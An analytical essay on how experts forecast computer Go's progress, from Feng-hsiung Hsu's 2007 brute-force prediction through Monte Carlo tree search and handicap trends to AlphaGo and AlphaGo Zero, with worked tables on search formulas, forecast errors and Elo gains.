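Feng-hsiung Hsu, who designed Deep Blue's chips, predicted in his October 2007 IEEE Spectrum article *Cracking Go* that engineers could build a Go machine of world-champion strength within ten years, using basically the same brute-force method as Deep Blue. He conceded that the best Go programs at the time still could not beat good human players.

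Hsu's forecast is the most detailed of the hardware forecasts. He specified how deep the machine would have to search, how many positions that would involve, how much computation it would take to score each one, and where the speed would come from. Most of these premises turned out to be less accurate than the date he predicted.

### What an extra ply was worth

Hsu's confidence came from chess. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Feng-Hsiung Hsu*, he recalls seeing a fast chess machine as a graduate student and wondering what one 1,000 times faster would do. Until the late 1970s, most chess programmers had tried to imitate people by searching only the moves that looked sensible. Chess 4.x, from Northwestern University, examined every legal move instead. David Slate and Larry Atkins, who wrote it, estimated its US rating at 1400 to 1600, but it won a tournament among players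 rated 1800 to 2000 after they moved it to a supercomputer, which let it look a little further ahead. Later measurements showed that each extra ply of search raised a program's rating by 200 to 300 points.

This premise is sound for chess. It fits Ken Thompson's figure of 200 points, and the gains continued up to Kasparov's level, although Hsu added that better evaluation and more selective search had also raised the ratings.

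Hsu had no such measurement for Go. He took Deep Blue's 12 plies as the target, assuming that top Go players calculate about as deeply as top chess players. AlphaGo's win did not test this, because AlphaGo did not search every move to a fixed depth.

### Cutting the tree to its fourth root

By Hsu's figures, a chess position has about 38 moves and a Go position about 200. With ideal alpha-beta search, searching 12 plies means examining 38^6 positions in chess and 200^6 in Go, about 21,000 times as many. To close that gap, Hsu proposed null-move pruning. Deep Blue had not used it, even though Murray Campbell, one of the technique's inventors, was on the team.

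Null-move pruning works because a player can nearly always do better than pass. Suppose a chess program is examining a line in which it has just won the enemy queen. Before searching all its own next moves, it tries passing, which gives the opponent two moves in a row, and searches what follows two or three plies less deeply than usual. If it is still well ahead, a real move would presumably leave it at least as well off, so it stops examining that line. The program can prune the same way within the shallower search. Hsu estimated that null-move pruning and alpha-beta together reduce the effective branching factor to about the fourth root of the number of moves.

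| 12-ply search | Positions | Time at Deep Blue's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, alpha-beta | 38^6 ≈ 3.0×10^9 | 15 seconds |
| Go, alpha-beta | 200^6 = 6.4×10^13 | 3.7 days |
| Go, alpha-beta and null moves | 200^3 = 8×10^6 | 0.04 seconds |

If the estimate were right, searching 12 plies would take nearly 400 times fewer positions in Go than it took Deep Blue in chess. Hsu claimed only that Go would take no more positions than chess, and the cube root would have been enough for that. He also pointed out that passing is legal in Go but not in chess, so the technique's main risk in chess does not arise in Go.

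Some Go programmers had already tried null-move pruning. In Shriver's *Former Deep Blue Research working on Go* (2007), a discussion on the computer-go mailing list, Erik van der Werf reported that it made his program's search trees much smaller but its play consistently weaker. Magnus Persson's program searched deeper with it but played no better, though he said he might have made a programming mistake. Rémi Coulom, who wrote the Go program Crazy Stone, and Don Dailey, who had worked on both chess and Go programs, blamed the shallower search used to test a pass. A threat in Go can take many moves to carry out, so a search that stops early misses it, and the program wrongly treats passing as safe.

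Eric Boesch gave another reason. Early in a game of Go, most moves are nearly as good as the best one, so a player has to choose badly several times before falling a whole move behind. He estimated that null-move pruning would prune little in the first six plies, half the depth Hsu was aiming for. These are informal reports about a few programs, but nobody in the discussion reported that null-move pruning had made a Go program stronger.

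### Deciding which stones are alive

The machine also had to score the positions at the end of its search. Hsu estimated that a program must search 1,000 to 1,000,000 positions to find out whether one group of stones will live. A typical game can have more than ten such groups on the board at once, and the fate of one may affect its neighbours. If the program had to consider them in every combination, it could have to search (10^6)^10, or 10^60, positions for a single evaluation.

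Hsu's solution was to store the result of each local fight along with a map of the points it depended on. The program could then reuse the result elsewhere in the tree as long as no later move affected those points. Chess programmers called this the method of analogy. One member of a chess programmers' forum, in jshriver's discussion *Deep Blue rehash and a possible Deep Go*, traced it to a 1970 book by the former world champion Mikhail Botvinnik. In chess, the method had made the tree three or four times smaller but slowed the program by the same factor. Hsu expected it to do better in Go, where a fight usually occupies a small part of a large board.

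He wrote that with such techniques it was "conceivable" that a full evaluation would take no more positions than the search for one group. That would reduce his worst case by a factor of at least 10^54, but he described no experiment showing that a program could achieve it.

Numenware's *Can the Game of Go Be Cracked by Brute Force?*, a blog post written in response, called this the main flaw in the forecast. It argued that deciding whether stones are alive is as hard as the original problem, and that local positions affect each other so much that a program would struggle to track which stored results still held.

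Boesch illustrated the difficulty with a single black stone in the middle of an empty board. Any player can see that it can live, but he bet that nobody would prove it in the next five years, even with a computer. He thought that in many practical positions, a glance or a hundred random continuations might give the right answer where a proof would take far too long. Hsu's method would have used most of its computation to prove things that a strong player only needs to guess correctly.

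### A machine a million times faster

Hsu estimated the hardware's speed by multiplying three gains of a hundredfold each. A single chip made with 2007 technology could be 100 times as fast as the whole of Deep Blue. Running 480 copies in parallel would give another factor of 100, and ten years of Moore's law would give a third factor of 100. The resulting machine would be a million times as fast as Deep Blue and search more than 100 trillion positions a second.

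These figures are slightly optimistic. Deep Blue's 480 chips reached only a sixth of their combined peak speed, and with similar losses 480 new chips would be 80 times as fast as one. A hundredfold gain in ten years requires speed to double every 18 months. If it doubles every two years, the gain is a factor of 32. With both corrections, the machine is about 260,000 times as fast as Deep Blue, which is two doublings short of a million.

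The first two gains, together worth a factor of 10,000, were available in 2007 to anyone willing to pay for the chips, and only the third required waiting. Hsu's "gut feeling" was that searching a trillion positions a second would be enough, and by his own figures the 480 chips would already have searched two trillion. His ten-year forecast therefore left a wide margin if he was right about the search.

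In Hsu's plan, pruning made the tree no bigger than Deep Blue's, which left enough extra speed to search up to a million life-and-death positions per evaluation. If he was wrong about null-move pruning, the tree would be 21,000 times too big, and the machine of 2017 would be too slow by a factor of between 21 and 21,000, depending on how much computation an evaluation takes. At Hsu's own rate of doubling, the date would move to between 2024 and 2039.

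### The right date for a different machine

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016, nineteen months before Hsu's ten years were up. *A Simple Analysis of AlphaGo* (Tian, 2016) reports that many people had expected programs to need another 10 to 30 years to catch up with professionals, so Hsu's date was much more accurate than most.

AlphaGo, the winning program, worked quite differently from the one Hsu had described. One neural network picked out the moves worth searching, and another estimated who was winning without working out whether each group of stones would live or die. According to Google Research's *AlphaGo*, Deep Blue had searched thousands of times more positions than AlphaGo did. Hsu had planned to search a million times more than Deep Blue, so his program would have searched billions of times more positions than AlphaGo. If the 2022 estimate is roughly right, AlphaGo's hardware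 was about 7,500 times as powerful as Deep Blue's. That is far less than the millionfold gain Hsu described, but somewhat more than the 5,000-fold gain needed to reach his trillion positions a second.

AlphaGo used a form of Monte Carlo tree search, a method Hsu had doubted. Early programs of this kind judged positions by playing many partly random games to the end. In a sidebar to his article, Hsu acknowledged their recent success on the 9×9 board, but he had a hunch that they "won't play a significant role" in beating the best humans on the full board.

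Go programmers disagreed about this hunch. One said that Hsu had lost his credibility over it, while another, Steve Uurtamo, thought he was right, because nothing yet showed that the method could reach that level. Fotland suspected that Monte Carlo programs did well against other programs but less well against people. Boesch pointed out that two of them, MoGo and Crazy Stone, were rated 2 to 3 kyu on a server where they played people. Fotland put Many Faces at 4 to 6 kyu and accepted that both programs were stronger. In July 2014, IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* recommended that Go programs skip evaluation entirely and use Monte Carlo tree search, which "actually has a chance at cracking Go".

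Hsu's project at Microsoft Research Asia in Beijing seems to have ended without a Go machine. Reliable Plant's *Brute-force analysis needed to master complex game* reported in 2007 that he was looking for Chinese graduate students to design a preliminary version. He hoped to use programmable chips, which would be much cheaper than custom ones. His group later built hardware from such chips, but for ranking web pages. *Distributed RankBoost Acceleration Using FPGA and MPI for Web Relevance Ranking* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2008) and *An FPGA-based accelerator for LambdaRank in Web search engines* (Gao and Hsu, 2011) describe two of these systems. Microsoft Research presented a Go program, The Path of Go, in December 2010, but credits it to four other people.

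So Hsu's design never had a real test. The closest thing to one was a chess-style Go program by the chess programmer Chrilly Donninger and Peter Woitke, which Boesch placed about 600 Elo points behind the best programs on the 9×9 board. But it ran on hardware far short of what Hsu had in mind.

AlphaGo's victory is therefore poor evidence for Hsu's reasoning, even though it came within the time he forecast. Two errors in his argument offset each other. The failure of null-move pruning should have made his forecast too early, but neural networks made such a deep search unnecessary.

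Dailey made the opposite mistake in 2007. He correctly thought that Monte Carlo search was the most promising method, but his hunch was that no program would beat the top professionals for a few decades. In 2016, anyone who compared only the dates the two men had predicted would have concluded that Hsu understood computer Go better.

Hsu's article opens with a 1957 forecast by Herbert Simon, a pioneer of artificial intelligence, that computers would surpass humans at chess within ten years, but they took forty. A better test of a forecaster's model is whether its intermediate claims hold, and Go programmers had evidence against null-move pruning before Hsu's article appeared.

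### Whether more computation was the main thing

Hsu's defenders could reply that he was right on the most important point, that more computation would win. People who doubted this had a poor record. Coding Horror's *Thanks For Ruining Another Game Forever, Computers* describes a 2006 prediction by the same writer that faster hardware was unlikely to bring meaningful gains in chess from then on, and admits it was completely wrong.

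Dailey made the same case for Go in 2007. He reported that Monte Carlo programs gained a nearly constant number of Elo points each time their speed doubled. Uurtamo objected that the measurements on the full board covered only weak programs, and that the gains might shrink well before professional level. Dailey answered that people had predicted the same for chess for decades, based only on a feeling, and that the gains there had tapered off very slowly.

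This reply is a strong argument against the view that Go was beyond the reach of computation. But it supports a weaker claim than Hsu's, one that doesn't include a date. To predict a date, a forecaster has to know how much stronger a given method gets with extra speed. Hsu knew how much this could vary, since he had written that chess programs improved measurably with processing power "once the switch to brute force had been made".

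Switching to Monte Carlo search let Go programs benefit from faster hardware. In 2007, Fotland expected Monte Carlo programs to improve much faster than traditional ones like his own Many Faces, because they could use more computing power. He then built a Monte Carlo version of Many Faces that kept much of the old program's Go knowledge. According to the US Go Archive, the new version became the computer Go world champion while running on a cluster with Microsoft's new Windows HPC Server 2008, and later played at a strong 1-dan level on Fotland's own 16-core machine.

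## Monte Carlo tree search and the forecasts of 2011 to 2015

Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind Fotland's new version of Many Faces, dates from 2006. Rémi Coulom used it that year in Crazy Stone, and Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published a rule for deciding where such a program should search. Within a few years, forecasters had measurements of how much stronger a Go program became with more computation, and a series of dated results against professionals, both of which Hut and Hsu had lacked. Their forecasts of when a program would beat the best humans in an even game still ranged from 2015 to 2040.

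### How the search works

A playout is a fast, partly random continuation of a game to its end. By then the two sides have filled or enclosed nearly every point, so a program can work out who has won from the rules alone. One playout is very weak evidence of how good a move is, but the share of wins over thousands of playouts is a usable estimate of it.

A program could run the same number of playouts for every legal move. Monte Carlo tree search is more selective. It stores a tree of moves and keeps two counts for each: how many playouts have passed through the move, and how many of those the side making it went on to win. It then repeats four steps until time runs out:

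1. Selection: starting from the position on the board, the program follows the stored tree downwards, using a formula to choose a move at each position.
2. Expansion: at the edge of the tree, it adds a new move.
3. Playout: from there, it plays a game to the end.
4. Back-up: it adds the result to the counts of every move along the path and discards the rest of the playout.

The selection formula, in its usual form, gives each move the value

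w/n + c × √(ln N / n)

where n is the number of playouts through the move, w is the number won, N is the number of playouts through the position, and c is a constant that the programmer tunes. The first term is the move's average score. The second is an exploration bonus, which is large for moves with few playouts, because their averages could easily be wrong.

Suppose a program has run 100 playouts on three candidate moves, with c set to 0.5:

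| Move | Playouts | Wins | Average | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 42 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.73 |
| B | 20 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.24 | 0.74 |
| C | 10 | 3 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.64 |

The program gives the next playout to B, although A has the better average. If B loses it, B's total drops to 0.71 and the program goes back to A. If B wins, its total rises to 0.76 and it gets another playout. If the averages stayed as they are, C would get its eleventh playout after about 300 in all. Out of 10,000 playouts, A would receive about 9,800, B about 170 and C about 23. The program never abandons C completely, because a move's bonus keeps growing slowly until its next playout. This gives C a chance to recover if its early results were just unlucky.

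*Go-bot, Go* (Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto, 2014), the print version of an IEEE Spectrum article, explains why a program should not simply play the move with the highest win rate when its search time runs out. A move with 7 wins in 10 playouts has a higher win rate than one with 65,000 wins in 100,000, but the standard error is 14 percentage points for the first and about 0.15 for the second. Programs therefore usually play the move with the most wins.

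Monte Carlo tree search avoids both of the old obstacles. It spends only a few playouts on most moves and follows the promising ones much deeper, whereas alpha-beta search has to deal with every legal move at every level. It also needs no evaluation function, because it scores only finished games. Hsu had allowed for searching up to a million positions to find out whether one group of stones would live, but a playout continues to the end of the game, by which point the group has either survived or been captured.

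With the formula alone, a program would start slowly on a full-size board because it would have to try about 250 moves before it could compare them. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a common shortcut, in which the program also credits a win to every point where the winner placed a stone during the playout. Those points cover about half the board, so each playout adds a little evidence about many moves.

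Programs of this kind still contained knowledge of Go. Zen, the strongest program of the time, had used hand-written Go knowledge in its playouts from the beginning, including many patterns and special code for ladders, according to a reader of the blog post *Computers are very good at the game of Go* (2012). The reader was correcting the post, which had described Zen as having almost no such knowledge. Go knowledge makes each playout slower but more realistic, so programmers had to test whether the added realism outweighed the lost speed. Another reader estimated that nine out of ten sensible-looking additions made a program weaker.

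Playouts could also mislead, because random moves rarely play out a long ladder correctly. The website computer-go.info records a game in September 2008 that MoGo, a French program running on 800 processor cores, lost easily after chasing a ladder from move 39 to move 73. The ladder could not work because the opponent had an extra liberty.

### What faster machines were worth

Before 2006, faster processors hardly improved Go programs. According to computer-go.info, the methods of the best programs "did not scale well, if at all", and progress had slowed even though processor speeds were still doubling every two years.

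Extra speed gives tree-search programs more playouts, and researchers could measure how much these improved play. Grace's *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013) summarises two experiments. In 2008 Don Dailey tested MoGo alongside a much weaker program, FatMan. He started them at about equal strength, with 64 playouts a move for MoGo and 1,024 for FatMan, and then repeatedly doubled the amounts. In 2011 Petr Baudiš and Jean-loup Gailly varied the playouts of a program called Pachi and measured its rating against a different program.

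Each doubling of computation added roughly 100 Elo points, enough to win about 64% of games against the same program with half the computation. The gain shrank with further doublings, as Uurtamo had suspected in 2007, though Dailey's experiment did not reach professional level. Baudiš and Gailly also found that clusters of separate computers gained less than a single machine with shared memory.

These measurements let people forecast progress in Go from computing power without guessing how much skill more computation would add. Bob Hearn, a computer scientist at Dartmouth College, did this in August 2008, after MoGo had beaten the professional Myungwan Kim with nine handicap stones. One of MoGo's programmers had said that the program won 63% of its games against a version with half the computation. Hearn equated that advantage with half a stone, so one stone required four times the computing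 power, or four years of Moore's law. Kim thought that he would have a hard game if he gave MoGo eight stones. At four years per stone, Hearn's forecast was that a supercomputer would match Kim in 32 years, in 2040.

The result surprised Hearn, because ten years seemed "intuitively reasonable". He noted that the calculation assumed, optimistically, that the gain per doubling would last and, pessimistically, that the method would not improve. He guessed that better software might cut a decade from the estimate.

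By Hearn's calculation, programs should have gained about one stone by March 2012. They had gained about five, on a machine with less than a hundredth as many cores as MoGo's. His hardware trend was reasonable, and his figure for the value of a doubling in computing power agrees with the later experiments. The calculation was wrong because it assumed a fixed method, and the methods improved even though the programs of 2012 still belonged to the same family as MoGo.

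### From nine stones to four

MoGo's win over Kim was the first in a series of wins by programs against professionals on the full board. The table shows some of them, from the list kept by computer-go.info.

| Date | Program | Opponent (professional dan) | Handicap | Processor cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2008 | MoGo | Myungwan Kim (8) | 9 stones | 3,200 |
| December 2008 | Crazy Stone | Kaori Aoba (4) | 7 stones | 8 |
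| August 2011 | Zen | Kozo Hayashi (6) | 5 stones | 26 |
| March 2012 | Zen | Masaki Takemiya (9) | 4 stones | 22 |
| March 2014 | Crazy Stone | Norimoto Yoda (9) | 4 stones | – |
| March 2015 | DolBaram | Chikun Cho (9) | 4 stones | – |

Most of these were single games, so the table is a rough guide. Kim beat MoGo twice at seven stones in September 2008, and Yoda beat Zen at four stones on the same day he lost to Crazy Stone. People also learned how to play against programs. In short matches in Taiwan in February 2009, whenever each side won at least one game, the human had lost the first game and won all the later ones.

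Games against ordinary players gave a steadier measure of progress. Zen, by the Japanese programmer Yoji Ojima, played regularly on KGS, a Go server that rates people and programs on one scale. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* gives Zen's rank as 1 dan in 2009, 3 dan in 2010, 4 dan in 2011 and 5 dan in 2012. Grace, who tracked Zen into 2013, estimates that it improved by close to one dan a year, and that Go programs in general improved by about one stone a year over three decades. The evidence for the early part of that longer trend is weak, because programs seldom played people then and Grace had to rely on programmers' recollections.

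Then progress nearly stopped. O Meien, a top professional who had played against several programs, described the change in an October 2013 column for a Japanese computing magazine, *見通せない向こう側になにかがありそう* (O, 2013). He wrote that programs had gained about a stone a year since adopting Monte Carlo methods but had come no closer to the top players in the past year. He could not tell whether the current approach would ever produce an even contest. He suspected that programs were wasting information, because they kept only the winner of each playout and threw away the margin and the final position.

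In *囲碁に対する2つの情報工学的アプローチ*, a doctoral thesis on computer Go, Araki (2017) likewise says that programs hardly improved between about 2012 and 2015. In March 2015, Cho beat Crazy Stone after giving it three stones. That November, DolBaram lost to the Chinese professional Lian Xiao with four stones and with five, and won only with six. By then AlphaGo, which combined tree search with neural networks, had beaten a professional in five even games, but DeepMind did not announce this until January 2016.

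### Tromp's bet

One forecast from this period began as a wager in 1997. Darren Cook, a software developer, had asked Go programmers and others when a program would first reach 1 dan. John Tromp, who later counted the legal positions, thought the answers were too optimistic and offered to bet that no program would beat him in a match before 2011. Cook accepted the bet for $1,000.

They settled it in London in the last days of 2010. Tromp, by then a 2-dan amateur, beat Many Faces by four games to none. According to a note on computer-go.info before the match, Zen ought to be strong enough to win, judging by its KGS rank, but its author would not enter it. In January 2012 Tromp played Zen in a rerun of the match and lost by three games to one.

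Tromp won a thirteen-year bet with about a year to spare, and possibly only because the strongest program did not play. Most people who answered Cook's survey had expected a dan-level program earlier than one appeared. Some experts therefore overestimated Go programs, contrary to the usual story that experts always underestimated them.

### Extending the trend

In 2011 Hiroshi Yamashita, who wrote the Go program Aya, extrapolated the trend in playing strength and predicted that programs would overtake the best humans in four years. In *AlphaGo and AI Progress*, an essay published the day before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol, Brundage (2016) describes this forecast as one year off and cites it as evidence that extrapolation works better than intuition.

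Yamashita's date was good, but the trend behind it did not continue. The predicted date depends heavily on which handicap results are used. From August 2008 to March 2012, the handicap fell from nine stones to four, or 1.4 stones a year, and at that rate it would have reached zero in early 2015. In March 2015 programs still needed four stones, so anyone who repeated the calculation then would have found a rate of 0.76 stones a year and a date in the middle of 2020. A line through the results of 2012 to 2015 alone never reaches zero. Brundage acknowledges the slowdown and thinks it would have led Yamashita to adjust the forecast, which would have made it worse.

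A smaller forecast failed in the same way. In the thread *Computers reach 6d on KGS* (2012), a member of a Go forum wrote in March 2012 that if progress stayed steady, a program playing at normal speed would be 7 dan by September. Brundage dates Zen's brief appearance in the 7-dan range to January 2016, more than three years after the predicted date, and attributes it to the addition of neural networks.

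The philosopher Nick Bostrom used much the same trend in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, writing that programs had been gaining about one dan a year and might beat the world champion in about a decade if that continued. This was six years longer than Yamashita's forecast, even though the rate was similar and programs were stronger by then, so the two must have disagreed about how far programs still had to go. At one stone a year, closing a gap of four handicap stones would have taken until 2018.

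### Judgement and guesswork

Other forecasters gave no calculation. Coulom, whose Crazy Stone had just beaten Yoda with a four-stone handicap, told *Wired* in 2014 that it would take "maybe ten years" for a program to win without one. Schaeffer and colleagues, writing that July, expected programs to match the grand masters "eventually" if programmers kept adding knowledge to the playouts, but they gave no date. Schaeffer did say it had become plausible that a program would soon beat the grand masters, which ten years earlier he had not expected to live to see.

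Michael Bowling, who had led the work that essentially solved a two-player form of poker, was more optimistic. At a conference in early 2015, Brundage asked him when a superhuman Go program would exist, and Bowling said in five years at most.

Few Go players agreed. In a June 2015 forum poll, phillip1882's *when do you think computers 9 dan?*, three people chose 2020, eight chose 2025, six 2030 and four 2035 or later. The question was imprecise because a rank of 9 dan means different things on different servers, but 18 of the 21 voters expected to wait about ten years or more. AlphaGo beat its first professional less than four months later. People in Japan had also thought that a win over a professional in an even game was about ten years away, according to IPSJ Magazine's *ディープラーニングを用いたコンピュータ囲碁* (2016).

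| Forecast | Made in | Basis | Date implied | Error against March 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearn's calculation | 2008 | gain per doubling of hardware | 2040 | 24 years late |
| Hearn's intuition | 2008 | judgement | 2018 | 2 years late |
| Yamashita | 2011 | trend in strength | 2015 | 1 year early |
| Bostrom | 2014 | trend in strength | about 2024 | 8 years late |
| Coulom | 2014 | judgement | about 2024 | 8 years late |
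| Bowling | 2015 | judgement | 2020 at the latest | none |
| Forum poll, median vote | 2015 | judgement | 2025 | 9 years late |

Simple models tend to beat gut feeling in other fields, which supports Brundage's case for extrapolation, but this table adds little to that case. The best and worst forecasts with a single date were both extrapolations, and Hearn's gut feeling was far more accurate than Hearn's arithmetic. The choice of what to extrapolate may matter more than the choice between extrapolation and gut feeling. Yamashita projected playing strength, which reflects improvements in both software and hardware. Hearn projected only hardware and had to make a separate assumption about software.

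The judgements have a different fault, which is that the estimate stayed at ten years while programs gained five stones. Hearn felt in 2008 that even play was ten years away. In June 2011 a member of the forum thread *Computers reach 5d on KGS* guessed "maybe 10 years" to better-than-human play. Coulom said ten years in 2014, and the Japanese magazine reports the same figure for the time just before AlphaGo. The estimate was nearly right in 2008 and became less accurate as even play approached. The stall after 2012 gave people some reason to push the date back, but "ten years" may often have meant only that the speaker could not see how it would happen.

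Nearly all the forecasters in the table were also predicting what very small teams would achieve. Grace lists nine programs written by individuals or pairs, including Zen, Crazy Stone and Many Faces, and five written by university groups. Brundage recalls hearing that game-AI specialists at a meeting about a year before AlphaGo's first win became public had agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress. Such a forecast depends on whether someone decides to make that effort, and trends in playing strength could not have shown this.

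### How little a few forecasts can prove

Seven forecasts are too few to rank methods, and these seven are not a fair sample. Brundage complains that people cherry-picked the pessimists to make AlphaGo's victory look more sudden. The complaint is justified, but it applies to the optimists too. Brundage described his private conversation with Bowling after AlphaGo had beaten a professional, and he would have had less reason to mention Bowling's answer if it had been thirty years. Yamashita's extrapolation became worth citing because it was nearly right.

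Some forecasts turn out to be accurate by chance. Suppose that in 2011 ten people had each picked a year at random from the next thirty. The probability that at least one would pick a year within one of 2016 is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%. A single near miss like Yamashita's would therefore be expected from a modest number of guesses, whether or not anyone had a good method. Judging the method would require a list of all the forecasts made with it, including the forgotten ones.

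The 1997 forecasts show the same bias in the other direction. Hut's forecast of a hundred years became famous. Three weeks after it appeared in *The New York Times*, Finney (1997), in *Re: Computers and games*, told a mailing list about the Foresight Exchange, an online betting game. Players could bet on whether a computer would become Go champion before 2020, and the odds stood at about 60% in favour.

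## AlphaGo and the dispute over whether it beat the trend

While tree-search programs were stuck at four handicap stones, two groups were training neural networks to predict a strong player's next move. Clark and Storkey (2014), in *Teaching Deep Convolutional Neural Networks to Play Go*, predicted up to 44.4% of expert moves. Their network consistently beat GNU Go, a program from before the tree-search era, and won some games against Fuego, a strong tree-search program, while using a fraction of the time. Maddison, Huang and colleagues (2014), in *Move Evaluation in Go Using Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, reached 55%, which they equate with the accuracy of a 6-dan human. Their network did no search, yet played as well as a tree-search program that simulated two million positions per move.

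Both papers came out in December 2014, six months before the forum poll in which most voters expected to wait about ten more years. Aja Huang and David Silver, who worked on the second paper at DeepMind, later became lead authors on the AlphaGo paper. At Facebook, Tian and Zhu combined a network of this kind with tree search in a program called darkforest. According to Brundage, its best version reached a solid 5 dan on the KGS server, two or three dan higher than a few months before.

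### How AlphaGo learned

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaGo in three stages.

The first stage produced a policy network, which assigns each legal move a probability of being played. It learned from about 30 million positions from 160,000 games between players of 6 to 9 dan on KGS. Each training step adjusted the network slightly to make the human's move more probable. In games it had not seen, its first choice matched the human move 57% of the time, whereas a random choice among 250 moves would match 0.4% of the time. Programmers still helped the network by supplying the number of liberties of each string and whether a ladder would work.

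In the second stage, a copy of this network played about 1.3 million games against earlier versions of itself. Training made the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less so, which changed the aim from imitating people to winning. The new version beat the original in more than 80% of games. Without any search, it won 85% of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source program, which ran 100,000 playouts a move. The network of Maddison and colleagues had won 11% against Pachi.

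The third stage produced a value network, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. DeepMind first trained it on complete human games, but successive positions in a game differ by only one stone and share the same outcome, so the network memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the training games and 0.37 on new ones. DeepMind then had the stronger policy network play 30 million games against itself and took a single position from each. This brought the two errors to 0.226 and 0.234.

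The value network was the fast evaluation function that computer Go had lacked. One evaluation was nearly as accurate as averaging many playouts by the stronger policy network, and took 15,000 times less computation. The three training stages took about three weeks, one day and one week, each on 50 graphics processors (GPUs).

### How the networks steer the search

AlphaGo's search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search. At each position in the stored tree, it chooses the move with the highest value of

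Q + c × P × √N / (1 + n)

where Q is the move's average result so far, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win, P is the probability that the policy network gives the move, N is the number of simulations through the position, n is the number through the move, and c is a constant, which DeepMind set to 5. The second term is an exploration bonus, as in the older formula, but it now depends on how plausible the move looks to the network.

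Suppose 100 simulations have passed through a position:

| Move | Probability | Simulations | Average | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.10 | 0.42 | 0.52 |
| B | 0.35 | 30 | 0.05 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| C | 0.001 | 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The next simulation goes to B. If the averages of A and B stay the same, the search won't select C until about 1,600 simulations have passed through the position. Under the older formula, the search tried every legal move once before comparing any of them.

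When a simulation reaches the edge of the tree, AlphaGo scores the position in two ways. The value network gives an estimate, and a much simpler policy plays out the rest of the game, choosing each move in 2 microseconds, compared with 3 milliseconds for the main network. AlphaGo averages the two scores and, as older programs did, passes the result back up the tree.

As Google Research explains, the policy network makes the search narrower and the value network makes it shallower. In a May 2017 talk reported by Andy Okun, Silver said that the version that beat Lee Sedol examined about 100,000 positions a second and looked up to 50 moves ahead. At that rate, it would examine 18 million positions in three minutes. If the program had spread them evenly over 250 moves per position, it would have seen only three plies ahead. An even tree that is 50 plies deep and ends in 18 million positions has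 1.4 moves per position. AlphaGo's real tree was far from even, so 1.4 is only a rough measure of its width. By comparison, the full game tree has 250 moves at each of 150 plies.

Silver put Deep Blue's speed at 100 million positions a second, 1,000 times AlphaGo's. With Hsu's figure of 200 million, the ratio is 2,000. But if AlphaGo's hardware was 7,500 times as powerful as Deep Blue's, as the 2022 estimate has it, AlphaGo used about 15 million times as much computation on each position. The forecasts based on counting positions did not account for such a large increase in computation per position.

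DeepMind also tested AlphaGo with parts removed, running it on one machine with five seconds per move. On DeepMind's rating scale, a difference of 230 Elo points corresponds to about one amateur dan.

| Program | Elo |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo, complete | 2,890 |
| AlphaGo without the value network | 2,416 |
| AlphaGo without playouts | 2,177 |
| AlphaGo without the policy network | 2,077 |
| Crazy Stone | 1,929 |
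| Zen | 1,888 |
| AlphaGo's policy network, no search | 1,517 |

Removing any one part made AlphaGo two to three and a half dan weaker, but it was still stronger than earlier programs. With the search removed as well, it no longer was. Brundage writes that AlphaGo outperformed all earlier programs even without tree search, but that was true only of the version without playouts, which still used tree search.

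### From Fan Hui to AlphaGo Zero

In October 2015, AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, a 2-dan professional and the European champion, in all five formal games. Fan won two of the five informal games, which had shorter time limits. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016, and a new version called AlphaGo Master later won all 60 of its online games against leading professionals. In May 2017, AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then ranked first in the world, 3–0.

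AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind presented in October 2017, used no human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues replaced the two networks with one that outputs both move probabilities and an estimate of who is winning. The network's input is only the stones, without the extra information about liberties and ladders, and the search uses no playouts.

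Training starts from random play. For every move of a game against itself, the program runs 1,600 simulations, which usually find a better move than the network's first guess. Training then shifts the network's probabilities towards the moves that the search preferred, and its estimate of the outcome towards the game's actual result. Each improvement to the network also improves the searches used to train it further.

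After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol. It ran on four of Google's special-purpose AI chips (TPUs), while the older version used 48. A larger AlphaGo Zero network, trained for 40 days, beat AlphaGo Master, another earlier version, 89–11. AlphaGo Zero learned to read ladders surprisingly late, although they are among the first things people learn.

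The larger network was also strong without search. When it played its first choice on every move, it had a rating of 3,055, only 89 points below the version that beat Fan Hui using 176 GPUs. By the Elo formula, it should win about three games in eight against that version while evaluating only one position per move. The size of the game tree therefore does not set a minimum on the search that professional-level play requires.

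### A decade ahead of which trend?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who had long argued that AI might improve abruptly, wrote in January 2016 that AlphaGo was at least a decade ahead of the trend in computer Go. He cited DeepMind's paper, in which Silver and colleagues wrote that people had previously thought such a win was "at least a decade away". That describes expectations, which are a poor measure of the trend because people had kept expecting a win in about ten years for most of the period when programs were gaining five stones.

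AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* suggests measuring a jump by how many years of progress at the earlier rate would have produced the same gain. For Go, the result depends on how one treats the stall after 2012. The table counts one dan, or 230 points, as a year's progress. One column compares each version of AlphaGo with the best programs of 2015. The other compares it with a projection that starts from Zen's 5 dan in March 2012, placed 230 points below the 2015 programs, and adds one dan a year.

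| Version | Date | Elo | Years ahead of the 2015 programs | Years ahead of the extended 2012 trend |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo against Fan Hui | October 2015 | 3,140 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| AlphaGo against Lee Sedol | March 2016 | 3,739 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| AlphaGo Master | January 2017 | 4,858 | 12.7 | 8.9 |
| AlphaGo Zero | October 2017 | 5,185 | 14.2 | 9.6 |

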